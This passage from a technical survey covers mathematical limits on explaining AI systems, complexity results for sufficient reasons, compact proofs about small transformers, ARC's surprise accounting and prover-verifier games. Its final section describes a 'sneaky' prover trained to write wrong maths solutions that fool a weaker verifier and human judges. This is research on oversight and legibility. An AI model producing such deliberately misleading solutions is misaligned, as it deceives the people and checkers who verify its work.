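By Rao's complexity gap theorem, an explanation $g$ that is significantly simpler than the system $f$ must differ from it on at least one input. This follows from the definition of complexity, since otherwise the shortest program for $g$ would also be a program for $f$. But the theorem guarantees only a single difference. Suppose a network with 110 yes-or-no inputs follows a simple rule except on one randomly chosen combination of inputs. Specifying the exception takes about 110 bits, and an explanation that leaves it out is wrong on only one of about $10^{33}$ possible inputs.

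Rao also claims that, for almost every function of $n$ yes-or-no inputs, any explanation at least about $n$ bits shorter than the full table of $2^n$ outputs is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This is false as stated. An explanation that stores 90% of the table and answers "no" for the rest would be wrong on only about 5% of the inputs. The proof multiplies the number of possible explanations of at most $k$ bits, about $2^k$, by the chance that a given one is right on at least three quarters of the inputs, which is at most about $2^{-0.18 \cdot 2^n}$. The product is small only when $k$ is below about $0.18 \cdot 2^n$, so the proof works only for explanations less than about 18% as long as the table.

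Other results concern $L$-Lipschitz functions, whose outputs at any two points differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the points. For functions of $d$ inputs that each range from 0 to 1, Rao divides the input space into small cubes and gives one output value for each cube. With $L = 1$ and a tolerated error of 0.1, this takes 64 cubes for two inputs and $16^{10}$, about a trillion, for ten. For a fixed $d$, the description needs at most on the order of $(L/\delta)^d \log(L/\delta)$ bits to keep the error below $\delta$.

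Rao concludes that the complexity of explanations grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but the cubes give only an upper bound. The average of $d$ numbers, for example, has a short program however large $d$ is. Rao's matching lower bound fails for constant functions, which are $L$-Lipschitz and have short, exact explanations. The proof treats $L$, the maximum rate at which a function can vary, as a minimum. Even if the bound were correct, it would require explanations to grow only roughly in proportion to $d$.

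A counting argument shows that the length of an explanation grows exponentially with the number of inputs in the worst case. The input space can be filled with about $(L/2\delta)^d$ small bumps, each of which points up or down by $\delta$. No explanation can be within less than $\delta$ of two different patterns of bumps, so most patterns need at least about $(L/2\delta)^d$ bits. For ten inputs, with $L = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, that is about ten million bits. A trained network may be much more regular than a random pattern of bumps. Rao notes that realistic data often lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are inputs, in which case the exponent in the upper bound might be 10 instead of 1,000.

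A local explanation only has to match the system near one input. Rao claims that its length grows with the logarithm of $Lr/\delta$, where $r$ is the radius of the neighbourhood. The proof works when $r$ is at most $\delta/L$, because the output then hardly changes and the explanation can just state it. For a scheduler that gives each delivery a risk score, the explanation would be that the score is also about 0.7 on days very like today. For larger neighbourhoods, the proof uses a separate value for each of about $(Lr/\delta)^d$ regions but leaves the bits needed to store them out of the explanation's length. A local explanation never needs to be longer than a global one, since a global explanation also works locally, but the proof doesn't show that local explanations are exponentially shorter.

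Rao derives from these results a regulatory impossibility theorem, under which no framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can interpret, and negligible error. Rao argues that some systems are too complex for any human to understand, so every interpretable explanation of them is wrong on some input. This conclusion does not follow if regulators care about average error, because the argument requires worst-case error, under which being wrong on one input in $10^{33}$ counts as much as being wrong on all of them. Rao also equates capability with complexity, but a program only a few lines long can find a valid schedule whenever one exists, by trying every schedule.

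The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, which Rao suggests may be impossible. The theorem does not settle whether it is, because interpreting an output is closer to justification than to reproduction. Rao also makes a more practical proposal, that regulators should specify, for each purpose, which inputs an explanation has to cover, how much error they will tolerate and what kinds of explanation they will accept.

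Rao's measure doesn't account for what the listener already knows, because $K(g)$ is the length of a description for someone who starts with nothing. Suppose the scheduler follows a 40-page manual with one rule changed, and the dispatcher knows the original manual by heart. By Rao's measure, the explanation is as long as the manual. By conditional complexity, $K(g \mid y)$, where $y$ is the dispatcher's premise base, it is as long as the changed rule. The complexity gap theorem still holds for conditional complexity, by the same short argument.

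### The quadrilemma

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, consider only explanations with no error. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed interpretation program can use it to compute the probability of any output from the AI system, to any precision. Their "quadrilemma" is that four conditions cannot all hold: the environment is complex, the system performs well, the explanation is short enough for people to interpret, and the explanation is completely faithful.

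Let $Q(o \mid i)$ be the probability that the system gives output $o$ for input $i$. Its log-perplexity, $-\log_2 Q(o \mid i)$, is the number of bits by which the correct output surprises the system, so a better system has a lower value. Let $e_i$ be a completely faithful explanation of how the system behaves on input $i$, written with at most $L$ bits per character. Suzuki and Wang prove that

$$-\log_2 Q(o \mid i) + L|e_i| + 2\log_2(L|e_i| + 1) \ge C(o \mid i) + c.$$

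Here $C$ is conditional Kolmogorov complexity for programs that need not mark their own end, and $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the system, the input or the output.

The proof builds a program that prints $o$ from $i$. The program contains the interpretation program, the explanation, and a code word for $o$. The explanation gives the system's probabilities, so an efficient code needs only about $-\log_2 Q(o \mid i)$ bits for this code word. The extra logarithmic term counts the bits that mark where the explanation ends. No program that prints $o$ from $i$ can be shorter than $C(o \mid i)$, so the inequality follows.

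Suppose the correct output has a complexity of 10,000 bits and the system's log-perplexity is 2,000 bits. Ignoring the constant, the explanation has to supply about 8,000 bits, less 26 for the logarithmic term. At 7 bits per ASCII character, that is about 1,140 characters, or roughly 190 words.

This is short enough to read in a minute, and the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the output. A program can always print $o$ by containing it, so $C(o \mid i)$ is at most the length of $o$ plus a constant. To illustrate how far AI systems exceed human capacity, Suzuki and Wang point to a model with 7 billion parameters. Stored at 4 bits each, the parameters take 28 billion bits, while someone reading English day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year. The parameters are a completely faithful explanation, but reading them would take at least seven years. The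 inequality does not show that every faithful explanation must be close to that long.

Treating many questions as one input gives a stronger bound on reproducing the whole system. Suppose a scheduler has learned the preferences of 100,000 customers. Each customer's preferences take 20 bits that nobody could derive from the other data, and the system predicts them with a surprise of 1 bit. A single explanation that covers all the customers must supply about 1.9 million bits, or 270,000 characters. A person could read this in a few hours, but most of it would be a list of preferences.

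The inequality requires almost nothing for the scheduling itself, because a short program can find the correct answer from the constraints by trying every schedule. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that a short program for the task would make the quadrilemma harmless, and that their theorem ignores computing time.

One objection to the quadrilemma is that complexity and log-perplexity may be nearly equal. If outputs are partly random, even a perfect system has an average log-perplexity equal to their entropy, $H$. Suppose the complexity is 10,000 bits, of which 9,950 are noise. The system's log-perplexity cannot average less than 9,950 bits, so the inequality requires at most 50 bits of explanation, or about six characters. If $H$ replaced the complexity in the inequality, even an empty explanation would satisfy it.

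In reply, Suzuki and Wang prove that average complexity can exceed entropy by any amount. Their example is an environment that always requires the same long, incompressible string. The entropy is zero because the required output never varies, but a system that reliably prints the string cannot have a faithful explanation much shorter than the string. This shows that the inequality is not trivial, but few real tasks consist of repeating one random string.

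Their own inequality also limits the difference. For a system whose probabilities exactly match the environment's, the average complexity exceeds $H$ by at most about the number of bits needed to describe those probabilities. The quadrilemma can therefore require a long explanation only if the environment has regularities that take many bits to describe. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that language has such regularities, because text generation worked poorly before large models existed. Nobody can compute the complexity needed to test this directly.

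They do show why the complexity of the environment's probabilities would be a bad measure on its own. If a simple distribution is changed by moving a tiny amount of probability to one very long, random output, an exact description has to specify that output, but a system that ignores that output performs almost as well. Rao's $K(f)$ can likewise be large because of exceptions that hardly ever matter.

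The listener's knowledge appears in the quadrilemma only through the constant. If the interpretation program already contained a copy of the AI system, a single character could be a completely faithful explanation, and the inequality would still hold because the constant would be negative enough. Even a one-kilobyte interpretation program, at 8,000 bits, would be enough to remove the minimum explanation length in the 10,000-bit example. A program that read explanations as a dispatcher does would have to include English, arithmetic and everything the dispatcher knows about the depot. As with Rao's measure, one could add the dispatcher's premise base to the condition, so that the inequality counted only what is new to the dispatcher.

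Suzuki and Wang conclude that AI governance should assume that explanations will always be incomplete. This is reasonable advice for explanations meant to reproduce a large system, but their theorem does not quantify how much faithfulness an explanation must give up. It treats an explanation with one negligible error the same as one that is mostly wrong.

### Measures that include the user's knowledge

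Jung and Nardelli (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, made the user's background part of the definition. They represent what a user understands about a case by a summary $u$, such as the prediction the user would have made. An explanation $e$ is some further information about the case, and its value is the conditional mutual information between the explanation and the system's prediction $\hat{y}$:

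$$I(e; \hat{y} \mid u) = H(\hat{y} \mid u) - H(\hat{y} \mid u, e).$$

This is the average number of bits by which the explanation reduces the user's uncertainty about the prediction.

Suppose the scheduler predicts a van's delay as 3 times the traffic, plus 2 times the load, plus the rain, where the three quantities are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The prediction has a variance of $9 + 4 + 1 = 14$. For a newcomer who knows none of the three, the traffic is the best single fact to mention. It reduces the variance to 5, which provides $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(14/5)$, or about 0.74 bits, of information about the prediction. A dispatcher who has already seen the traffic report learns nothing from hearing it again, so the best fact to mention is the load, which provides $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 5$, or about 1.16 bits.

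In this linear case, choosing the best few facts means finding the few variables that, together with the user's own summary, best predict the system's output, and statisticians have standard methods for this. Jung and Nardelli tested the approach on an aerial photograph of Helsinki, where the system predicted a pixel's brightness from nearby pixels. They assumed that the user's summary was the average brightness of the nearby pixels and did not measure what real users know.

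*Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) uses a similar quantity to choose the system rather than the explanation. It favours systems whose predictions have low entropy given a signal from the user. For example, in a hate speech filter, the signal could be whether a post contains certain keywords. The resulting system needs less explanation because users can already guess what it will do.

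These measures are relative to the listener, but they quantify how much an explanation reveals about the prediction, not its length or the effort of following it. The most informative explanation is therefore to announce the prediction. Jung and Nardelli exclude this by restricting which explanations are allowed, for example to a few of the system's inputs. A dispatcher who asks for a justification has usually heard the decision already. If $u$ includes the decision, $H(\hat{y} \mid u)$ is zero and every explanation provides zero bits of information about it.

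### The facts that fix a decision

A justification has to connect a known decision to facts about the case. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies several ways of doing this for models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. One is to give a sufficient reason, a set of input features whose values fix the output whatever the other features are. In the paper's example, a journal's automatic system rejects a submission because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points. Given these two facts, nothing else about the submission could have changed the result.

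The most useful sufficient reason is usually one with the fewest features, and a reason can be longer than necessary even when none of its features can be removed. Suppose the scheduler drops a delivery when its points add up to at least 6. It gives 5 points for a late order, 3 for a distant address, 2 for a small parcel and 1 for a new customer. A delivery with all four features scores 11, so it is dropped. "Late and distant" is a sufficient reason, with 8 points, and no single feature is enough. "Distant, small and new" is also sufficient, with exactly 6 points. Removing any of its three features would make it insufficient, but it is still one feature longer than "late and distant".

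For a linear model like this, a shortest reason is easy to find. One ranks the features by how strongly they favour the decision and adds them in that order until the remaining features could no longer reverse it. In a decision tree, the questions on the path to the decision form a sufficient reason, but it may not be a shortest one. If a tree first checks whether a parcel is fragile and then drops late orders in both cases, the path includes fragility although lateness alone determines the decision. Barceló and colleagues proved that finding a shortest reason for a tree's decision is NP-complete. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) shows that approximate answers are also hard to find.

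Neural networks are harder still. With 1,000 features, there are about 8 trillion ways to choose five, and for each choice the other features can take $2^{995}$ combinations of values. Asking whether some five features are sufficient has the form "there is a set of features such that for every completion ...". Problems of this form make up the class $\Sigma_2^p$, and Barceló and colleagues proved that this one is among the hardest in the class for neural networks. The table gives their results, where P means that a polynomial-time method exists.

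| Question about one decision | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most $k$ features? | NP-complete | P | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Would changing at most $k$ features reverse the decision? | P | P | NP-complete |
| How many completions of a partial input get a "yes"? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

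The class #P consists of counting problems, and theorists believe its hardest problems are harder than any problem in $\Sigma_2^p$. None of these classifications relies on the exponential time hypothesis.

The results partly support the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks. They give no overall ranking of trees and linear models, because each is easier for one of the questions. Under a further assumption from complexity theory, Barceló and colleagues also proved that, for networks whose weights have few digits, finding the smallest change that reverses a decision is harder with 36 layers than with 6. These are all worst-case results about how hard it is for a computer to find an explanation. Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have measured what people find interpretable.

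A debate could help with the hardest question in the table. The system names five features, and an opponent tries to find an input that has the same values for those five but gets a different decision. The judge only has to run the network on that one input, but the opponent may need exponential time to find it.

A reason that works for nearly all inputs would often be good enough. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019), Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues look for a set of input features that, when held fixed, keeps the output the same with probability at least $\delta$ if the other features are random. This makes the exact problem harder, because checking a set now involves counting the completions that preserve the output. If small errors in the probability are acceptable, a set can be checked by sampling random completions. But finding a small set remains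 hard. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a set within a factor $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $\alpha$ is any positive constant. For $d = 1{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, this factor is about 500, while listing every input gives a set at most 1,000 times larger than the smallest. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) shows that the exact problem is easier for decision trees, where it is in NP.

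Some overseers want to know whether a particular feature matters at all, such as a customer who asks whether the scheduler used their postcode. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022) studies the problem of deciding whether a feature belongs to any sufficient reason that contains nothing superfluous. The problem is in P for decision trees, but for neural networks the paper shows only that it is in $\Sigma_2^p$.

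Even in a linear model, it can be harder to show that a feature never matters. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that checking whether a set of features determines a linear model's decision for every input is coNP-hard. Suppose the postcode has a tiny weight. It can change a decision only if some combination of the other features adds up almost exactly to the threshold, and finding one among many large weights is a well-known hard problem. A company may therefore find it easy to show that the postcode did not affect today's decision, but hard to show that it never will.

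In the simplest depot, a sufficient reason for the verdict that no schedule exists is much shorter than the 561 constraints. Suppose the depot has 100 regular customers and 30 slots, and today 11 customers have ordered and 10 slots are open. The sufficient reason consists of 31 facts, the 11 orders and the 20 closed slots. No smaller set is enough, because leaving out any one of them allows a day when every order fits. A dispatcher who already knows which slots are closed only needs to hear about the 11 orders. The standard definition still requires all 31 facts, because the verdict must hold for every possible combination of the other inputs, including those the listener knows to be false. A sufficient reason also leaves out the counting argument, so a dispatcher could know all 31 facts and still not see why they rule out a schedule.

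### Whether the depot should accept the decision

A correct justification can support a wrong decision. If the scheduler reports that no schedule exists because it still applies the abolished rule that vans must stay idle for an hour between trips, a sufficient reason will correctly list the orders and vans that led to the report. It won't include the rule, which is part of the system and not an input. A completely faithful copy would contain the rule, but a reader would have to find it among everything else the system does. A proof from the dispatcher's own premises is more likely to expose the rule.

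The complexity of the AI system does not limit this kind of evidence. A network with a trillion parameters can output a schedule or a short counting argument for the dispatcher to check. The relevant limits are those on proofs and debates. Haken's theorem implies that some proofs of impossibility are extremely long in resolution, and the lower bound of Li and colleagues applies when the verdict depends on many human judgments. The theorems of Rao and of Suzuki and Wang do not apply, because nobody has to reproduce the system.

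Evidence that a decision is acceptable doesn't show why the system chose it over other acceptable ones, though, or whether its decisions are fair overall. When there are eleven deliveries for ten slots, the scheduler can justify dropping any one of them by proving that one has to be dropped. If it drops the same customer every day, each decision may be acceptable on its own while the pattern is unfair. To find out why it keeps dropping that customer, the dispatcher needs justifications for many decisions or a description of the rule the system follows.

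The system's complexity matters again if a developer wants to show in advance that every future decision will be acceptable. A checker outside the network could reject any schedule that breaks a rule, without any explanation of the network. If there is no such checker, the developer has to prove that the network behaves acceptably on all inputs, and the length of that proof depends on how much regularity the developer can find in the network's weights.

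## Measurements of explanation length in small networks and circuits

A developer without an outside checker must argue from the network's weights that it behaves acceptably. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how much shorter such an argument becomes when its author understands how the network works. They used networks small enough to test on every possible input.

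### Proofs about 151 small transformers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each from a different random starting point, to name the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models, but these had only one layer and 8,320 parameters. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

A transformer's attention step assigns a weight to each item in the input. In these networks, raising a number by one multiplied its weight by about 3.4, so the largest number usually received most of the weight, and the network copied it to the output. Researchers call this kind of reverse engineering mechanistic interpretability.

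Each proof gives a lower bound on a network's accuracy. It combines a calculation, which computes the bound from the network's weights, with a general argument showing that the calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network of this design. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by counting only the arithmetic operations in the calculation, because the general argument is far shorter.

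The longest proof runs the network on all $64^4$ inputs, about 17 million. A "cubic" proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. It covers the input 20, 30, 50, 12 by checking only inputs that contain 50, end in 12 and include at most one other number, either 20 or 30. The number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible values. "Sub-cubic" proofs also use the finding that small numbers get little attention. They group all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst one in the group.

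The table gives averages over the 151 networks, with the counts rounded to powers of two.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic, with attention simplified | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% | $2^{12}$ |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than checking every input, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the guarantee by 25 points. The cubic method also works on longer lists. For lists of 20 numbers, it guaranteed 88.4% accuracy in under two minutes, while checking every input would take about $2^{148}$ operations.

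The last column, unexplained dimensionality, measures how little the proof's author understands about the network. It is the number of free parameters needed to describe the network's behaviour in full, if the proof's assumptions about the network's structure are correct. A proof that checks every input assumes no structure, so the description needs a score for each of 64 answers on each of $2^{24}$ inputs, or $2^{30}$ numbers. The cubic proof splits the network into five tables, which have 12,800 entries in total.

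Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, a correlation they call suggestive. It comes largely from the gap between the first row and the others. Among the sub-cubic proofs, the one with simplified attention leaves about half as many dimensions unexplained but takes about twice as many operations.

### Parts that could not be shortened

Gross and colleagues could not shorten the part of the proof that covers how the network copies the chosen number to the output. They had to multiply out the matrices for this step in full, partly because they did not understand how the network copies 64 different numbers through only 32 internal dimensions.

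Small errors were a more general obstacle. One pattern in the attention weights, the preference for larger numbers, was about 620 times as strong as the next. A proof can save work by simplifying each of the matrices that produce this pattern and bounding the error in each, but it must then allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, so the proof guaranteed essentially nothing. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, humanly understandable reason why such errors do not build up.

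Some of the loss is avoidable. Suppose two quantities are either both 0, or 10 and −10. Their sum is always 0, but a proof that takes the worst case of each separately can only guarantee that the sum is at least −10. Gross and colleagues raised the sub-cubic guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%, with about the same amount of computation, by taking into account what two quantities had in common.

An explanation also has to be true of the particular network. Some sub-cubic proofs keep only the strongest attention pattern. At the same proof length, these proofs gave better guarantees for networks in which that pattern was more dominant.

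The reader of a compact proof is a computer program, which *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes as a verifier that receives the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound. At one operation per second, a person would need about 24 days for the sub-cubic calculation and over four million years to check every input. These times apply only to someone who wants the same guarantee by the same method without trusting a computer. Even then they are upper limits, because a shorter proof may exist. Someone who trusts the computer only has to follow the general argument, whose length the measurement does not include.

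### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, considers proof too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* points out that a proof has to allow for every way parts of a network might interact, and that a lack of structure is hard to prove. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but anyone who treats the digits as random will expect it.

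In a heuristic explanation, one assumes there is no pattern until someone points one out, then revises the estimate. ARC produced such an explanation for the networks that find the largest number. It is roughly the cubic proof with estimates of the errors in place of worst-case assumptions, and its figures are much closer to the true accuracy than the proof's.

Such estimates can be badly wrong before someone finds the right pattern. In the depot with eleven deliveries and ten slots, two deliveries placed at random get different slots with probability 0.9. If the 55 pairs of deliveries were independent, every pair would get different slots with probability $0.9^{55}$, or about 0.3%. About 300 million of the $10^{11}$ possible assignments would then be valid schedules. In fact none is valid, because there are more deliveries than slots, and the estimate falls to zero once someone points this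 out.

ARC measures the quality of an explanation in bits:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

The first term counts the coincidences that the explanation relies on, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation. They correspond roughly to the length of a proof and the looseness of its guarantee.

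ARC's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. Its top and bottom halves each have seven AND or OR gates and take the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. NOT gates, which reverse a signal, are scattered over the connections. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs.

1. With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could equally well have been FALSE. The total is $0 + 256 = 256$ bits.
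2. The final gate is an OR. This costs 1 bit, since it could have been an AND. An OR of two random signals is TRUE three quarters of the time, so the total is $1 + 256\log_2(1/0.75) \approx 107.25$ bits.
3. The NOT gates follow a pattern. Each connection in the top half has a partner in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one of each pair has a NOT gate, and in later layers either both have one or neither does. There are 15 pairs, so this costs 15 bits. Partner signals are exact opposites at the start, with a correlation of −1. The correlation halves at each layer, because nothing is yet known about whether partner gates are of the same type. At the final gate it is −0.125, which makes TRUE slightly more likely, at 0.78125. The total is $16 + 256\log_2(1/0.78125) \approx 107.17$ bits.
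4. Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. This costs 7 bits for the seven pairs of gates. By De Morgan's laws, the bottom half is now the exact negation of the top half. One of the two must be TRUE, so the output is always TRUE. The total is $23 + 0 = 23$ bits.

The third step reduces the total by less than a tenth of a bit, but the fourth depends on it. If the explainer pointed out the AND and OR pattern before the NOT pattern, the total would rise to 114.25 bits, because the AND and OR pattern doesn't help on its own. A listener or a search program that judged each step by its immediate benefit might give up too soon.

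ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, negating it to get the bottom half and joining the two with an OR. A circuit with random gates would have all these features with probability $2^{-23}$, or about one in eight million. The explanation therefore accounts for all of the circuit's design, and there is no reason to expect a better one.

The fact that the circuit always outputs TRUE has a conditional Kolmogorov complexity of only a few bits, given the circuit. Surprise accounting assigns that fact 256 bits until someone explains it, but it also does not count the work of deduction. It adds no bits for applying De Morgan's laws or calculating the correlations, so it describes an idealized reasoner who sees at once what each pattern implies.

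For a person who knows De Morgan's laws, the 23 bits correspond to 23 comparisons between parts of the circuit. Testing every input would mean working out 3,840 gate outputs. The measure probably gives a fair idea of human effort here, but a person who didn't know the laws would need to learn them first.

### Objections to the accounting

Readers of ARC's proposal asked how it differed from the minimum description length principle, which selects the model that gives the shortest description of the data, including the description of the model itself. The author replied that the two ideas have the same motivation but different purposes. Given the 256 outputs, minimum description length would select a simpler circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE, whereas surprise accounting requires an explanation of why the existing circuit always outputs TRUE.

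Another reader asked why the OR gate counts as only one bit, since an explanation would also have to specify which gate it is about. The author answered that the figure assumes a reference class of circuits in which every gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR, and every connection is equally likely to have a NOT gate or not. The author admitted that this choice was somewhat arbitrary and an obstacle to a formal definition. If all 16 possible two-input gates were equally likely, noticing the OR would take four bits. Kolmogorov complexity has an invariance theorem, but surprise accounting does not yet have a counterpart that would limit the effect of this choice.

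The circuit example also starts from a fact already checked on every input, which is impossible for a large network. The author suggested starting from a sample instead. One could look for the best explanation of why a network fails less than once in a million runs, then work out how likely failure is under that explanation. If we knew only that the circuit outputs TRUE at least 99% of the time, the 23-bit explanation would probably still be the best one, and it shows that the output is always TRUE.

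For rarer failures, the author proposed first explaining the network's general performance and then adapting that explanation to the rare event. A reader compared the length of this adaptation to conditional complexity, $K(x \mid y)$, where $x$ explains the rare event and $y$ is the existing explanation. The comparison is still informal, but it would make the measure relative to what the listener already understands. For example, an overseer who knows how a scheduler handles ordinary days would need only the extra facts about the day it fails.

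ARC has since worked directly on the probabilities of rare events. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes experiments on language models with one to four layers.

### How large a network these methods can explain

By January 2026, ARC more or less fully understood a trained network with 32 parameters, but not one with 432. Both are from *AlgZoo*, ARC's collection of small networks trained on simple tasks. ARC counts an estimate of a network's accuracy as an explanation if it follows from the weights. Such a "mechanistic" estimate may not assume that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. Full understanding requires the total surprise to be at most the number of bits of optimization that selected the network.

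The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters. It finds the second-largest of two numbers and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. ARC's explanation costs about 40 bits:

- 14 bits for the signs and rough sizes of the weights
- 4 bits for which of two coefficients is larger in each of four regions of the input space
- 22 bits for two more regions, where the coefficients agree to within one part in 2,048

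ARC judges that 40 bits plausibly matches the optimization needed to find these weights. The explanation covers the regions one by one, and their number would grow exponentially in deeper networks.

The 432-parameter network finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC found neurons that track the largest number so far and others that track the largest with one number left out. These findings were enough to design a network by hand that was 99% accurate, but ARC could not use them to estimate the trained network's accuracy as efficiently as running it on random inputs does. Most of the trained network's 16 neurons have denser connections that the analysis does not explain, so the analysis gives a good way to do the task without fully explaining how this network does it.

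Compact proofs have had a similar problem. Researchers extended them to networks that do modular addition and other group operations, but had to write a new proof by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to automate this in principle using a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that learns one set of features to describe the activity in all of another network's layers. The main test used a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories.

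The proof follows the crosscoder's errors from layer to layer. If each layer could double an error, ten layers could make it about 1,000 times larger. The bounds were too loose to guarantee anything for the whole story-writing model. They were informative only within single layers of one type.

The proof handles one feature at a time, so features that act on the same neuron add to the error. With only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer, the crosscoder retained 10% of the performance it recovered with all its features. Training it to avoid interactions between features raised this to 63%.

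Random networks are much easier. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studied untrained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, or 327,680 weights. Its method approximates how each layer changes the distribution of the inputs, tracking averages, correlations and higher-order corrections, without running any inputs through the network. For the same amount of computation, the method's squared error was in some cases less than a hundredth of that from sampling.

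The table compares the sizes of the networks. Only the first row meets ARC's standard for full understanding.

| Result | Network | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| More or less full understanding | Trained to find the second-largest of three numbers | 32 |
| Useful guarantee for the whole network | Trained to find the largest of four numbers | 8,320 |
| Estimate more efficient than sampling | Untrained, four hidden layers | 327,680 |
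| Useful guarantees within single layers only | Trained to write stories | 33 million |

Depth is a problem even in untrained networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that if their method tracks corrections up to order $K$, its squared error is at most proportional to $(L/n)^K$ for $L$ hidden layers of $n$ neurons. With 256 neurons per layer, each further order would reduce this bound by a factor of about 64 with four layers but only about 8 with 32 layers.

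In 2026 ARC launched a public contest to find better methods, and the contest later moved to 32-layer networks. One entrant, Team Puffi, calculated the averages analytically through layer nine, then used samples to correct the estimate for the last layer.

These methods also need information about the structure in trained networks. ARC currently guesses that the best way to convey this structure is a series of programs that generate the network, each longer but faster to run than the one before. For AlphaZero, the first program would contain only the rules of the game and the learning algorithm. The series resembles the trade-off between hints and computing time in time-bounded complexity. One ARC researcher acknowledges that the group does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example.

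The weights alone may not be enough to find this structure. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so that a reader learns nothing from its code beyond its input-output behaviour, and one could do the same to a network. ARC therefore plans to monitor training and record structure as it forms. An observer who watched a network develop might then give a short explanation that nobody could find from the finished weights.

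## Experiments with human and model listeners

Other researchers have given explanations to people, or to language models weaker than the explainer, and tested what they could do with them. Several of these experiments come close to measuring one of the formal quantities, though they were not designed to measure inferential distance.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Completeness and soundness are normally designed into a protocol. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to produce them by training. A large language model, the prover, wrote solutions to grade-school maths problems. A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's training compute scored how likely each solution was to be correct.

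In each round, they first trained the verifier on right and wrong solutions from earlier rounds. They then trained the prover in two roles, rewarding it in the "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that convinced it. For comparison, they trained another prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and ended up largely unintelligible.

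Seventy-five people then made 15,983 judgments of whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors on the solutions optimized for correctness as on less optimized ones. After training with the verifier, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as those of the original model. But the prover gained only half as much in correctness as it did when trained on answers alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that the prover finally solved 60% of problems when trained with the verifier and 80% when trained on answers alone.

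Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that people found a text easier to check when a small model did, which the theorems on interactive proofs do not predict. Deception also seemed to transfer from the model to people, who found the sneaky prover's mistakes harder to spot in later rounds. In one late example, the prover divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, and concludes that a paint job needs four gallons instead of three. The evidence on deception is weaker because it comes from a pilot study. Ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected their judgments.

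In the theorems, soundness holds against every possible prover, but in this experiment the verifier only had to withstand provers of the same kind that had trained for a limited time. The results also depended on the relative sizes of the prover and verifier, which do not matter in the theorems. When the verifier was a ten-thousandth the size of the prover, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repeated phrases. When it was as large as the prover, it stopped becoming more robust and the solutions were again hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that these limits are real but cannot rule out that badly chosen training settings caused them.

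The verifier also read a single finished text and could not ask questions. The experiment therefore corresponds to written proofs, as in NP, and does not test the extra power of interaction. People judged whether a solution was correct but did not have to solve a similar problem afterwards, so the experiment measured conviction rather than understanding.

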